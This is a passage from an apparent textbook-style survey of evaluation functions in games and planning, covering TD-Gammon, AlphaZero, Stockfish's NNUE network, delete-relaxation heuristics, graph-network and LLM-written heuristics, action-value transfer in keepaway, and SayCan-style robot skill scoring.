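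Backgammon allows a cleaner comparison between learning from an expert and learning from play, because one person built a program of each kind. Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, trained Neurogammon on 400 games he had played against himself, treating his move in each position as the correct answer. Neurogammon won the 1989 Computer Olympiad and played at the level of an intermediate human. Its successor, TD-Gammon, learned by playing against itself. After every turn, it adjusted its network to bring the previous position's evaluation closer to the current one, or to the actual result once the game ended. Because it learned from actual results, TD-Gammon didn't need a hand-written proxy for winning, such as Samuel's fixed piece term.

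Tesauro reported in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* that the network reached a strong intermediate level when given only a raw description of the board. This made it about as good as Neurogammon, which used both expert moves and expert features. When Tesauro added hand-crafted features to the input, TD-Gammon came very close to the best human players. In 1993, after 1.5 million games against itself, it lost a 40-game series to the expert Bill Robertie by a single point. Because it learned from self-play, it also did not have to follow its author's habits. For some opening rolls it chose a safer move than the one experts recommended, and within a few years tournament players had mostly switched to the program's move.

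TD-Gammon was much weaker at deciding when to double the stakes. It had learned without the doubling cube, and Tesauro added a formula that turned its estimates into doubling decisions. In 1998 it lost a 100-game match by 8 points to Malcolm Davis, then the world champion, and it lost 32 points through a single doubling error. The network's estimates were good for the game it was trained on, but the cube added a new action and changed what a win was worth.

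### AlphaZero: one procedure, three networks

This approach took longer to succeed in chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues review the earlier attempts in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). NeuroChess, a network with 175 hand-made input features and TD training, won only 13 percent of its games against the program GnuChess. Later programs with learned functions reached master strength, but hand-written functions were faster, so programs that used them could search more positions, and they stayed ahead.

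DeepMind's AlphaZero, the subject of the paper, replaced both the evaluation function and the search. A deep network takes a position and returns two things: a probability for each move, and a value v between −1 and 1 for the expected result. To choose a move in training, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows promising moves down to a new position, evaluates it with the network and adds the value to a running average for every move on the path. The program then picks moves in proportion to how often the simulations tried them. When the game ends, the rules give the outcome z, which is +1, 0 or −1, and training reduces this loss:

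```
loss = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a)·log p(a) + c·‖θ‖²
```

The first term applies Monte Carlo training. If the network valued a position at 0.4 and the player to move won, the squared error is 0.36 and training raises the value. In the second term, π(a) is the share of simulations that began with move a, and p(a) is the network's probability for that move. The search chooses moves better than the network alone, so it acts as the stronger evaluator here. The last term keeps the weights θ small.

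Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's search suited a learned evaluation function because it averages over many positions, which tends to cancel the large errors a deep network sometimes makes on single positions. Traditional chess programs use alpha-beta search, which skips lines that can't affect the choice and assumes best play by both sides, so a single wrong score can decide the move. AlphaZero beat the Stockfish of the time while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, though the two ran on very different hardware.

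| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network input | 119 grids of 8 × 8 | 362 grids of 9 × 9 | 17 grids of 19 × 19 |
| Moves the network can express | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Games of self-play | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Opponent | Stockfish 8 | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) |
| Wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

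People often cite these results as evidence of general game-playing ability, which is fair for the learning procedure. DeepMind used the same algorithm, kind of network and settings in all three games, except for the amount of random exploration, which it scaled to the usual number of legal moves. But it trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with a general learning architecture but adds that a trained shogi network can't play Go well.

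As the table shows, the chess network can't take a Go position as input, because the grids have a different size and represent different things. Padding the grids would not help much, because the rules also differ. In shogi, for example, a captured piece changes sides and its new owner can drop it back on the board, so losing a piece is worse than it is in chess, and a network could not learn this from 44 million games of chess. The method of producing evaluation functions carried over from game to game, but each new game required another full training run.

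The procedure also needs exact rules that a computer can simulate, a clear result at the end, and enough computing power for tens of millions of games. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. These requirements are all hard to meet for a robot arm in a kitchen. Even within a single game, training does not guarantee that the network will evaluate every position accurately. People later beat very strong Go programs by leading them into positions that the networks misjudged.

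### How Stockfish evaluates a position now

AlphaZero's network was far too slow for a program that searches tens of millions of positions a second. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) explains that an alpha-beta program can use a weaker network, as long as it is better than the hand-written function and nearly as fast. In 2018 Yu Nasu designed such a network for shogi and called it NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". Chess programmers largely overlooked it until 2020.

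The version that Stockfish first used works as follows, according to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021).

1. The program describes the position twice, once from each king's point of view. Each description is a list of 41,024 yes-or-no entries, such as "my king is on g1 and my rook is on d1". There is one entry for each combination of king square, piece type and piece square, and at most 30 of them are "yes" at any time.
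2. Each entry has 256 learned numbers attached to it. The first layer adds up the numbers for the "yes" entries, which gives 256 totals for each king.
3. When a piece moves, the program corrects the old totals instead of starting again. In the position from the previous section where White mates with the rook, the move from d1 to d8 turns off one entry in each description and turns on another. The program subtracts one set of 256 numbers and adds one, where a fresh start would mean adding nine sets, one for each piece other than the kings. A capture turns off a third entry. Only a king move forces a fresh start, and only for that king's description.
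4. The program joins the two sets of totals, with the side to move first, and limits each number to the range 0 to 127. Two small layers of 32 units and an output unit then turn them into a score.

Nearly all of the network's 10.5 million weights are in the first layer, where the updating trick reduces the computation they require. The later layers have to be calculated in full each time, so they contain only about 17,500 weights. Stockfish still slowed from about 100 million positions a second to 50 million. The network also doesn't account for some of the rules, such as whether a king may still castle, so the search has to handle them.

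NNUE learns from a stronger evaluator. The first chess networks learned to predict the score that Stockfish's hand-written function gave after a search of moderate depth. *Chess AI* (2021) calls NNUE a search depth multiplier because the network gives in one evaluation roughly what the old function could find only by searching ahead. Programmers can then repeat the process with the improved program as the teacher. Each training score takes thousands of evaluations, and according to cp4space, making the data takes orders of magnitude more computation than training on it.

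The source of the training scores has since changed. For Stockfish 14, the developers combined billions of Stockfish's own scores with billions from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns from self-play in the manner of AlphaZero. For Stockfish 18, they used more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. The small, fast network now learns from a large, slow one, which learned from the results of its own games. Choosing the positions is still something of a craft, and *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) describes existing advice on it as vague and lacking explanations of why the techniques work.

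The switch to NNUE also allowed an unusually clean measurement of how much a better evaluation function improves play, because the developers, unlike Deep Blue's team, could play the same program against itself with only the evaluation function changed. Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation* reports the results from August 2020. In 60,000 fast games on a single processor thread, the network gained 93 Elo points, which means that it took about 63 percent of the available game points. In 40,000 slower games on eight threads, it gained 89 Elo points. Both figures already account for the program searching fewer positions with the network.

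Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against version 11. Doggers's estimate of 130 Elo points, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, is for the whole release, which also included other tuning. Stockfish still used the hand-written function for some positions until the developers deleted it in July 2023. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it.

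Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gains up to 44 Elo points against version 18 and wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses. Its training data consists of hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network. The developers removed a second, smaller network, which had handled lopsided positions since version 16.1 but misjudged some of them. Stockfish had a rating of about 3650 on the CCRL list in November 2026, higher than every other program that runs on ordinary processors.

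As with AlphaZero, but on a smaller scale, NNUE's design carried over to a new game and its weights did not. The design moved from shogi to chess so directly that each list kept some unused entries, apparently left over from shogi, but the chess programmers had to train new weights. Fischer random chess is a milder change, since the pieces move as they do in ordinary chess but start on shuffled squares, which makes the early positions unfamiliar. When the developers added such positions to the training data for Stockfish 15.1, the program gained up to 50 Elo in the version where each side gets its own shuffle, more than it gained in ordinary chess. The network could already score these positions because its inputs describe any arrangement of the pieces, but it evidently needed examples to score them well.

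### What people still write

Even when every weight comes from training, people decide what input the function receives and what counts as success. Silver and colleagues list all the knowledge they gave AlphaZero. The program had the complete rules and used them to generate legal moves and the resulting positions, to recognise when a game had ended and to score it. The rules also shaped the network's input, which in chess includes castling rights, repeated positions and a count of moves without progress. In shogi, the input also includes the number of captured pieces.

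The encoding matters more in a small network than in a large one, because a small network can learn less on its own. Hand-crafted inputs lifted TD-Gammon from intermediate to near-champion level, and Stockfish's developers went back to designing features after deleting their hand-written evaluation. Version 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, though the network still learns how much a threat is worth. Version 19 removed the redundant threat inputs and added inputs for pairs of pawns.

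The reward is the shortest part of the system and the hardest to remove. In AlphaZero, it consists of three numbers, one each for a win, a draw and a loss. If a designer changed the score for a draw from 0 to −0.5, the same procedure would produce a player that took more risks to avoid drawing. As with Samuel's piece term, learning can't correct the designer's choice of scores, because training uses those scores to measure progress.

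Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this division explicit for agents outside games in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His proposed agent scores a state by adding two costs. The designer builds in a fixed intrinsic cost, which measures immediate discomfort such as damage or low energy. A trainable critic predicts future intrinsic cost, and it learns from stored records of past states and the costs that followed them. The agent uses a learned model of the world to predict where its actions would lead, and looks for a sequence with a low total cost. In the terms used here, the intrinsic cost is a reward with its sign reversed and the critic is a value function. LeCun keeps the intrinsic cost fixed so that the agent can't drift from its purpose by learning new drives.

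The paper proposes a design rather than reporting on a working agent. Millidge's objection to fixed utility functions applies to parts of the design such as a cost function for harming a person, which depends on the agent's learned concept of a person, and that concept may change during training. A cost function that reads a battery gauge would be safe enough, because the gauge means the same thing before and after training.

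## Evaluation functions computed from a description of the rules

AlphaZero used the rules of chess to generate moves and recognise wins, but it had to play millions of games to learn how to evaluate positions. An automated planner, a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, can derive an evaluation function from the rules alone if someone writes them in a form it can analyse.

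### Actions as preconditions and effects

Planning researchers usually write the rules in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A state in PDDL is a list of the facts that are true. An action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true (adds) or false (deletes). One file describes the domain's kinds of objects, facts and actions, and another gives the particular objects, starting state and goal of a single task.

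For example, a small delivery domain has one truck, a depot and a shop. The action of loading a parcel looks like this:

```
(:action load
  :parameters   (?p - parcel ?x - place)
  :precondition (and (truck-at ?x) (at ?p ?x))
  :effect       (and (in-truck ?p) (not (at ?p ?x))))
```

To load a parcel, the truck must be in the same place as the parcel. Afterwards the parcel is in the truck and no longer at that place. Unloading does the reverse, and driving moves the truck between the depot and the shop. Suppose the truck is at the depot, three parcels are at the shop, and the goal is to have all three at the depot. The shortest plan takes eight actions: drive to the shop, load the three parcels, drive back and unload them.

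### Ignoring what actions undo

Computing the true remaining cost is usually as hard as solving the task, so planners solve an easier version of the task. Delete relaxation removes the delete effects from every action, so a fact stays true once it becomes true. After the truck drives from the depot to the shop in the relaxed task, it is at both places.

*Planning as heuristic search* (Bonet and Geffner, 2001) showed how a planner can extract heuristics from a task description automatically. Two standard ones, h_max and h_add, estimate how many actions it takes to make each fact true. The estimate is 0 for a fact that is already true. For any other fact, it is 1 plus the lowest estimate for the preconditions of any action that adds the fact. For a set of facts, h_max uses the largest of the individual estimates, while h_add uses their sum.

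In the delivery task, "truck at shop" costs 1. Loading a parcel requires that fact and "parcel at shop", which costs 0, so "parcel in truck" costs 2. Unloading at the depot requires "parcel in truck" and "truck at depot", which is already true, so "parcel at depot" costs 3. The goal consists of three such facts, so h_max is 3 and h_add is 9. h_max never exceeds the true cost, because a plan for the whole goal has to achieve the fact with the highest cost. But h_add can exceed the true cost, and here it includes the drive to the shop three times.

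*The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001) avoids this repeated counting by building an explicit plan for the relaxed task. Its heuristic, h_FF, first lists the facts the agent could make true within one step, two steps and so on, until the list contains the whole goal. It then works backwards from the goal to choose the actions. Getting the three parcels to the depot takes three unload actions, those need three load actions, and the load actions share one drive to the shop, so the relaxed plan has seven actions. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is NP-hard, so h_FF uses a relaxed plan that it can find quickly, even if it is not the shortest.

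| State | h_max | h_FF | h_add | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck at depot, parcels at shop | 3 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Truck at shop, parcels at shop | 2 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Truck at shop, parcels in truck | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Truck at depot, parcels in truck | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

At the start, h_FF is one too low because it leaves out the drive back, and this error is enough to stop a simple agent. The only possible first action, driving to the shop, lowers neither h_FF nor h_add. A hill climber, which moves only to states with a strictly better score, would therefore never leave the depot. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, found that hill climbing with h_FF solved only 30 of 900 competition tasks. Greedy best-first search with h_FF, which remembers the alternatives and can return to them, solved 298.

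Ignoring deletes is more harmful when actions use something up. If the truck has fuel for only one drive, the delivery is impossible, but the fuel never runs out in the relaxed task, so h_FF still returns 7. *The Metric-FF Planning System* notes that the heuristic can give a finite value to a dead end like this.

Spanner, a standard test domain, is built around such dead ends. A worker walks one way along a corridor, collecting spanners, and then tightens nuts at the far end. Each spanner works only once, so a worker who has left too many behind can't finish. In the relaxed task, one spanner can tighten every nut. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, report that h_FF and h_add each solved 30 of 90 Spanner tasks, the same number as an unguided search.

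In many other domains, the relaxation works well enough to use without changes. In business process management, which is far from the usual test problems, *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014) replaced each action that had uncertain results with one ordinary action per possible result, and then ran h_FF unmodified.

### Building an evaluation for an unknown game

In general game playing, a program receives the rules of a game it has never seen and has to play it without human help. The rules are written in the Game Description Language and specify the legal moves, their effects and a score from 0 to 100 for each player at the end. Some programs evaluate a position by playing many games to the end from it with partly random moves and averaging the final scores. If the moves are completely random, the average estimates the position's value for an agent that plays at random. Other programs derive an evaluation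 function from the rules. Michulke and Thielscher (2009) describe how these programs do so in *Neural Networks for State Evaluation in General Game Playing*.

Their example is Pentago, in which two players place marks on a 6 × 6 board made up of four 3 × 3 quadrants. After each placement, the player rotates one quadrant, and the first to get five marks in a line wins. The rules describe the board with facts of the form `cellholds ?q ?x ?y ?player`. The program can't rely on the names, so it infers what each slot means from how the rules use it. The values of `?x` and `?y` follow a fixed order, which suggests coordinates. The values of `?q` have no order but also help to identify a cell, so they must label separate boards. The remaining slot must hold the cell's contents.

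The program uses structures like these to build candidate features, such as the number of pieces on each side or a pawn's distance from the last row. It can also add general features, such as the number of legal moves. It then keeps features that are stable from move to move, quick to compute, correlated with winning or mentioned in the goal rule. It combines these in a weighted sum or a graded version of the goal rule. For example, if the goal is to have more markers than the opponent, the graded version scores the size of the lead.

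Michulke and Thielscher objected that such functions have a fixed form and learn nothing from play. Their system turns the goal rule into a neural network. In Pentago, White can complete a horizontal line in 12 places, and each becomes a unit with five inputs, one per cell, set to 1 for a white mark and −1 for anything else. Further units combine these 12 with the vertical and diagonal lines. With the paper's settings, a unit gives about 0.49 for five white marks, −0.44 for four, −0.90 for three and −0.99 for two. The network therefore gives higher values to positions closer to a win before it has played any games, and it can then train on results as TD-Gammon did. But a black mark in a line counts the same as an empty cell, although White can fill only the empty one.

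The opponent was Fluxplayer, which had finished in the top three at recent world championships. When both programs looked one move ahead in Pentago, the untrained network averaged 43 points to Fluxplayer's 57, and the trained one averaged 74 to 26. With five seconds per move, the untrained network was slightly ahead, and training added only 3 points. In a three-dimensional version of tic-tac-toe, training reduced the network's average from 61 to 54.5, possibly because the network overfitted to its own games.

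The method also works only if the program can expand the goal rule into a manageable number of cases. Pentago's rule for a horizontal line has 21 variables with at least three values each, which gives more than 10 billion combinations. The system reduced these to 12 only by detecting that most of the variables determine one another.

### Values learned once for a whole domain

A planner can also learn state values from small tasks in a domain and apply them to larger ones. A network with a fixed list of inputs can't do this, because every new object, such as a parcel, adds new facts. Graph neural networks can handle any number of objects with the same weights by giving each object its own list of numbers. In every round, the network updates each object's list using the lists of the objects that appear in a fact with it. After the last round, the network adds up the lists and uses the total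 to estimate the number of steps to the goal.

In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025) trained a policy alongside such a value function. They posted the paper in December 2025, but the work seems to date from about 2023. The value function learns by a form of TD learning, and training makes the policy more likely to choose moves that lead to better values than expected. The policy chooses among possible next states instead of actions because the set of actions changes with the objects.

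Networks trained with the better of the two methods solved 193 of 220 test tasks when the agent always moved to the most probable unvisited state. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, the networks trained on tasks with at most 9 balls and solved every test task, with up to 50 balls. In Blocksworld, where an arm rearranges stacks of blocks, they trained on tasks with at most 7 blocks and solved every task with up to 20.

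In Logistics, where trucks move packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities, the same method solved only 8 of 22 tasks. Part of the reason is that these networks can distinguish only what can be expressed in first-order logic with counting and two variables (C2). Suppose two cities are alike, each with a truck carrying one package. In one state, both packages are in their destination cities. In the other, each package is in the other's destination city. Every object has the same kinds of neighbours in both states, and so do its neighbours, however far one follows the links. So even with more training, the network must give both states the same value, although only the second requires a flight.

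Ståhlberg and colleagues raised coverage in Logistics to 91 percent by adding an input fact that indicates whether each package is in the right city. The remaining failures came from the training target, which was the exact number of steps left in a shortest plan. Finding shortest plans in Logistics is NP-hard, so a quick calculation is unlikely to give that number in tasks of every size. When the researchers trained the policy to reach the goal without going in circles, rather than by the shortest route, it solved all 22 tasks.

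Information travels one link per round, so a network with 30 rounds can't measure a path longer than 30 links, and in one grid domain the agent failed to approach rewards that were too far away. In Spanner, the networks failed on tasks with more spanners or nuts than they had trained on. Two variables are enough to recognise the dead ends in Spanner, but Ståhlberg and colleagues suspect that training included too few dead ends.

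This approach works less well on larger tasks. Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, trained state values on optimal plans for small tasks and tested them on seven competition domains. With one minute per task, the resulting policies solved 27 percent of tasks, compared with 55 percent for LAMA-first, a standard planner that needs no training. Results varied greatly by domain. The values still worked at size 100 in Ferry but already failed at size 8 in Floortile. They are also slow to use, because the network has to evaluate every possible next state before each move. Action values would avoid this delay, but ordinary training on the same plans gives even worse policies.

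### Heuristics written by language models

A person who knows the delivery domain can easily improve on h_FF by counting two actions for each parcel at the shop and one for each parcel in the truck. They then add two drives if the truck is at the depot and parcels are waiting at the shop, or one drive if the truck is at the shop and any parcel is still undelivered. The total is the exact cost in every state, but the rule is useless in any other domain. Experts used to write such rules by hand, and language models can now write them from the PDDL file.

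Corrêa and colleagues asked a model for 25 heuristics per domain, each a short Python program, and kept the one that solved the most training tasks. The best set, from DeepSeek R1, solved 373 of 720 test tasks, while h_FF solved 243 in the same planner. Even in Fast Downward, a much faster planner written in C++, the best standard heuristic, h_add, solved only 324. The test tasks were far larger than the training tasks, with up to 488 blocks in Blocksworld compared with 29 in training. In Floortile, however, DeepSeek R1's heuristic solved 4 of 90 tasks and h_FF solved 10. A bad heuristic can waste time but can't produce an invalid plan, because the planner still applies the rules.

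Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp gave the language model more specific feedback instead of selecting heuristics by score. They wanted heuristics that a hill climber could follow to the goal without getting stuck. A checker looks for a state from which no action improves the score, and the language model receives that state and rewrites its program. In one Blocksworld example, two blocks have to swap places, and each sits on top of the other's destination. The first heuristic scored this state 4, but the score rose to 5 after the arm picked up either block, because the heuristic counted the covered destination only then. The final version counts the mutual blocking from the start, so the score begins at 6 and falls to 5 when the arm picks up a block.

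This took an average of 3.4 programs per domain instead of 25. Hill climbing with the finished heuristics solved 623 of 900 tasks, while the earlier selection method, rerun with the same language model and a best-first search, solved 573. The hill climber got stuck only once in 2,700 test runs, and every other failure was a timeout.

None of these heuristics guarantees the shortest plan. The search algorithm A* finds it if the heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost, a property called admissibility. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write each heuristic and prove this property in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of the proof. The proof has to show that the heuristic is 0 at the goal and that no action lowers it by more than the action's cost. If every action costs 1, a state with a value of 12 is then at least 12 actions from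 the goal.

The language model produced a heuristic and a valid proof for all 13 domains, at an average cost of about $17 each. On 900 competition tasks from ten of the domains, LeanPlan solved 281 and Scorpion, the leading planner for finding shortest plans, solved 221. The Spanner domain accounts for 42 of the 60 extra tasks, and Scorpion did better in four of the ten domains. The language model could not have memorised the other three domains, because they had never been public. On their 270 tasks, LeanPlan solved 67 and Scorpion solved 51.

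Each of these programs works in only one domain. Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, used language models to write heuristics that, like h_FF, work in any domain. The models repeatedly rewrote the programs that were most promising on ten training domains. The best resulting heuristic is a variant of h_FF that adds a penalty when several actions in the relaxed plan change the same variable, which can indicate conflicts that delete relaxation ignores. It solved 368 of 720 test tasks in eight other domains, 16 more than h_add. That lead may be partly luck, because Gestrin and Seipp chose the heuristic from the products of many runs by its test results.

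| Comparison | Tasks | Standard method | Written by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrêa and colleagues | 720 | h_FF 243; h_add in a faster planner 324 | 373 |
| Pereira and colleagues, any plan | 900 | h_FF 298 | 623 |
| Pereira and colleagues, shortest plan | 900 | Scorpion 221 | 281 |
| Gestrin and Seipp, one heuristic for all domains | 720 | h_max 153; h_FF 350; h_add 352 | 368 |

The rows are not comparable, because the planners, time limits and language models differ. The approach also works in hierarchical planning, where the planner breaks large tasks into smaller ones. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026), the generated heuristics together solved 155 of 180 problems, while the better standard heuristic in the same planner solved 132. This comparison favors the language models, because it counts a problem as solved if any of their many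 candidate heuristics solved it.

### Where the generality comes from

In a PDDL description of the six-cell corridor, each step adds the fact that the agent is in the new cell and deletes the fact that it is in the old one. For this simple task, h_max, h_add and h_FF all return exactly the number of moves to the goal. If we move the goal, shut the door or replace the one-cell move with a two-cell move, we edit a line or two of the description and the planner recalculates its estimates. The learned table of values gave wrong numbers after each of these changes.

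With the key in cell 1, delete relaxation again leads to underestimates. An agent in cell 3 without the key needs seven moves, but h_max gives 3 and the other two give 5, because the relaxed agent is still in cell 3 after it has walked left to fetch the key.

The procedure works across domains because someone supplies a correct transition model for each one. The learned networks also depend on this model, which they need to list the possible next states, and so do the programs that language models write. Even LeanPlan's proofs apply only to the PDDL description, which may not match the real system. When LeanPlan checked the competition's training tasks, it found one in Floortile that listed a tile as both occupied by a robot and clear, so a second robot could have moved onto it.

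Games and planning competitions come with descriptions of their rules. For a robot arm in a kitchen, someone would have to write such a description, or the robot would have to learn it, before a planner could compute any of these heuristics. The description would need to include, for example, what happens to a cup when the gripper closes on it.

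## Tying an evaluation to the actions an agent can take

Action grounding means connecting an evaluation to the actions a particular agent can take, and it involves a choice between state values and action values. A robot arm with no description of its kitchen can learn that a cup in the gripper is better than a cup on the table, but to use that state value, it has to know which movement leads from one situation to the other. It could instead learn action values, which score the movements directly, but those scores apply only to movements written in the form it trained on.

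### A model or an encoding

Chess programs and planners can use state values to look ahead because the rules give the next state exactly. Evaluators that judge a robot's progress from camera images also score states, but they can't choose a movement by themselves because they don't predict the state it would lead to.

Action values need no such look-ahead, which also saves time. Müller and colleagues timed both kinds of value on ten planning domains with three network designs, and state values took 4 to 18 times as long on average. The gap was widest in Childsnack, where one design took 28.6 hours with state values and 0.7 hours with action values. In Blocksworld, two of the three designs were about equally fast with both kinds.

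The disadvantage of action values is that they need a fixed format for describing actions. Like a table with one column for each action, a network with one output for each action can't score new ones. A more flexible network takes a description of the action as an input and can score anything that fits the format. Q-functions for web agents, for example, score clicks and typed text. Robots need this kind of network because their movements are continuous. One second of motion for a two-armed robot can take 840 numbers to describe, so the robot can't score every possible motion and has to choose among a few candidates.

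### Copying values by hand

Taylor, Stone and Liu (2005), in *Value Functions for RL-Based Behavior Transfer*, moved action values between two tasks with different states and actions. They used keepaway, a practice game in a soccer simulator in which keepers try to hold on to the ball while takers try to win it. The reward is the time the ball stays in play. With three keepers against two takers, the keeper on the ball can hold it or pass to either teammate, and it sees 13 distances and angles. With four keepers against three takers, it has four actions and sees 19 distances and angles.

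Their main value function divides the range of each number into overlapping intervals and stores a weight for every combination of interval and action. The value of an action is the sum of the weights for the intervals that the current numbers fall into. After training on the smaller game, the function has no weights for a pass to a third teammate or for the six new numbers. The researchers filled these gaps by hand:

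- They gave "pass to teammate 3" the weights of "pass to teammate 2".
- They gave each new number the weights of the most similar old one. The fourth keeper's distance from the centre of the field, for instance, got the weights for the third keeper's distance.
- They set any weight that the earlier training had not reached to the average of the others.

A keeper that starts with these values can't tell the two longer passes apart, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the values are not correct. Starting with them still made learning much faster. The table shows how long the four keepers trained before they could hold the ball for an average of 9 seconds.

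| Episodes of the smaller game | Hours on the larger game | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.26 | 15.26 |
| 1 | 12.29 | 12.29 |
| 100 | 4.02 | 4.22 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 5.85 |
| 18,000 | 1.24 | 98.01 |

A short period of practice on the smaller game cut the total training time by almost three quarters. Longer practice shortened the second stage further, but it is worthwhile only if someone needs keepers trained on the smaller game anyway or can reuse the learned values many times. Keepers that started with arbitrary nonzero weights took longer than those that started from zero, so the gain did not come simply from starting with nonzero weights.

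A neural network benefited less. It needed 397 hours when trained from scratch, 222 hours after 100 episodes of the smaller game, and 393 hours after 500 episodes. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the longer training fitted its weights too closely to the smaller game. The mapping was also cruder, because it set all the new connections to an average instead of copying them from similar inputs and actions.

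The tasks suited this method because the two games had the same reward and physics, and the actions were already fairly abstract. Hand-written code turned "pass to teammate 2" into the necessary turns and kicks, so a pass meant much the same in both games. Taylor and colleagues had no general procedure for finding such a mapping, and they thought that identifying similar states and actions might be the approach's main limitation.

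### Rating skills by name

If a robot's actions have names, a language model can help to evaluate them. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, used this idea in SayCan, a system for a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. The robot had a library of short skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". For each one, SayCan multiplied two estimates:

```
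score(skill) = p(skill is a useful next step | instruction)
             × p(skill succeeds | current state)
```

PaLM, a large language model, rated how well each skill's name continued a written plan for the instruction. A learned action value estimated the skill's expected return. In training, a skill received a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, so without discounting its expected return was its chance of success. The robot multiplied the two scores for each skill, carried out the skill with the highest product, added its name to the plan and repeated the calculation.

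Suppose someone has spilled a drink and the robot can't see a sponge. The language model might score "pick up the sponge" at 0.6 and "find a sponge" at 0.3. If the learned values for their chances of success are 0.05 and 0.9, the products are 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. The project page for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* shows a real case in which the learned values overrode the language model in this way.

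Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. It chose a correct sequence of skills for 84 percent of them and carried out 74 percent successfully. Without the learned values, it planned 67 percent correctly. The values helped most on 11 instructions that tested whether the system took account of the current situation, for example by giving the same instruction when part of the job was already done. SayCan planned 64 percent of these correctly with the values and 18 percent without them. The values made no difference on instructions that spelled out the task in simple terms.

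The researchers could change either half of the score without changing the other. When they replaced PaLM with a smaller language model, FLAN, correct plans fell to 70 percent, but the rest of the system still worked. They also added skills for opening and closing drawers by supplying the skills' names and value functions and an example for the language model. SayCan then planned all 21 drawer tasks correctly and did no worse on other instructions. However, the robot completed only a third of the drawer tasks, because the skills often failed when it had to perform several in a row.

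Adding a new skill to the language model's half of the score taklittle more than a name, but the other half, the value function, has to be trained on what this particular robot can do. Ahn and colleagues traced 35 percent of SayCan's errors to the value function. One possible reason is that a value could describe a different policy from the one the robot was using. The values came from policies trained by reinforcement learning, but the robot could carry out a skill with a policy trained by imitation, which succeeded more often at the time. The system also had trouble recovering when a skill failed despite a high value.

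### Learning only from the right actions

Names also solve part of the encoding problem in planning. Müller and colleagues represent each available action as an extra object in the network's graph, linked to the truck, parcel or block it involves. The same weights can then score any number of actions, even in tasks much larger than those the network was trained on. But when the researchers trained such a network on optimal plans, it gave nearly the same value to every action.

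Suppose a truck and the only parcel are at a shop, and the parcel has to go to the depot. Loading the parcel first gives a plan of three actions, while driving away empty adds two wasted actions, for a total of five. The training data come from the optimal plan, so they contain the action "load" with a target of 3 and nothing about driving away. A network that ignores the action and returns 3 for both fits these data perfectly. It has learned only the value of the state, so the agent has to choose between the two actions at random.

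This happened in practice. Averaged over the ten domains, the three network designs estimated the cost of the planner's own actions to within 0.5 to 2.2 steps, but their estimates for those actions and the others differed by less than one step. State values trained on the same plans had less trouble, probably because the agent compares different next states, which give the network different inputs, such as a parcel in the truck and a parcel at the shop.

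The researchers fixed the problem by adding a penalty to the training loss. If h*(s) is the length of the shortest plan from the current state, the penalty is:

```
penalty = Σ max(0, B − Q(s, a))     over all actions a that the planner did not take
B = h*(s) + 1
```

In the delivery task, B is 4, so a value of 3 for driving away gets a penalty of 1, and training pushes the value up to at least 4. The true value is 5, but 4 is enough to rank loading first. The bound is wrong when two actions are equally good, for example when the truck could load either of two parcels first. Müller and colleagues accept this error because the planner's choice should still rank first, which is enough to follow an optimal plan.

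A second version of the penalty uses an admissible heuristic to raise the bound where it can, which it did for 17 percent of the actions not taken. It also gives dead ends a very high cost. Computing this bound requires the next state for each action, so training requires a transition model even though choosing actions doesn't.

The penalties made a large difference. In one set of tests, Müller and colleagues increased the size of the tasks until the policy solved fewer than 30 percent of them. With their best network design, policies using ordinary action values reached size 5 in Blocksworld, those using state values reached 52, and those using action values with the second penalty reached 55. In Floortile, the three figures were 8, 8 and 62. These tests had no time limit, so the improvement came from better choices rather than from the speed of action values.

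State values had solved only about half as many competition tasks as the planner LAMA-first. Action values with the second penalty solved 60 percent of the tasks, slightly more than LAMA-first, although the planner remained well ahead in Rovers and Satellite. The original failure of action values therefore came from data that showed only correct choices, not from a weakness of action values in general.

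### A vision-language model that scores robot movements

A robot has no list of alternative actions to penalise, and its tasks can last for minutes. In *SEEQ*, Singh, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an action value function for such tasks. They started from PaliGemma, a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text) with 3 billion parameters. Their system, SeeQ, chooses among the movements that the robot's policy suggests.

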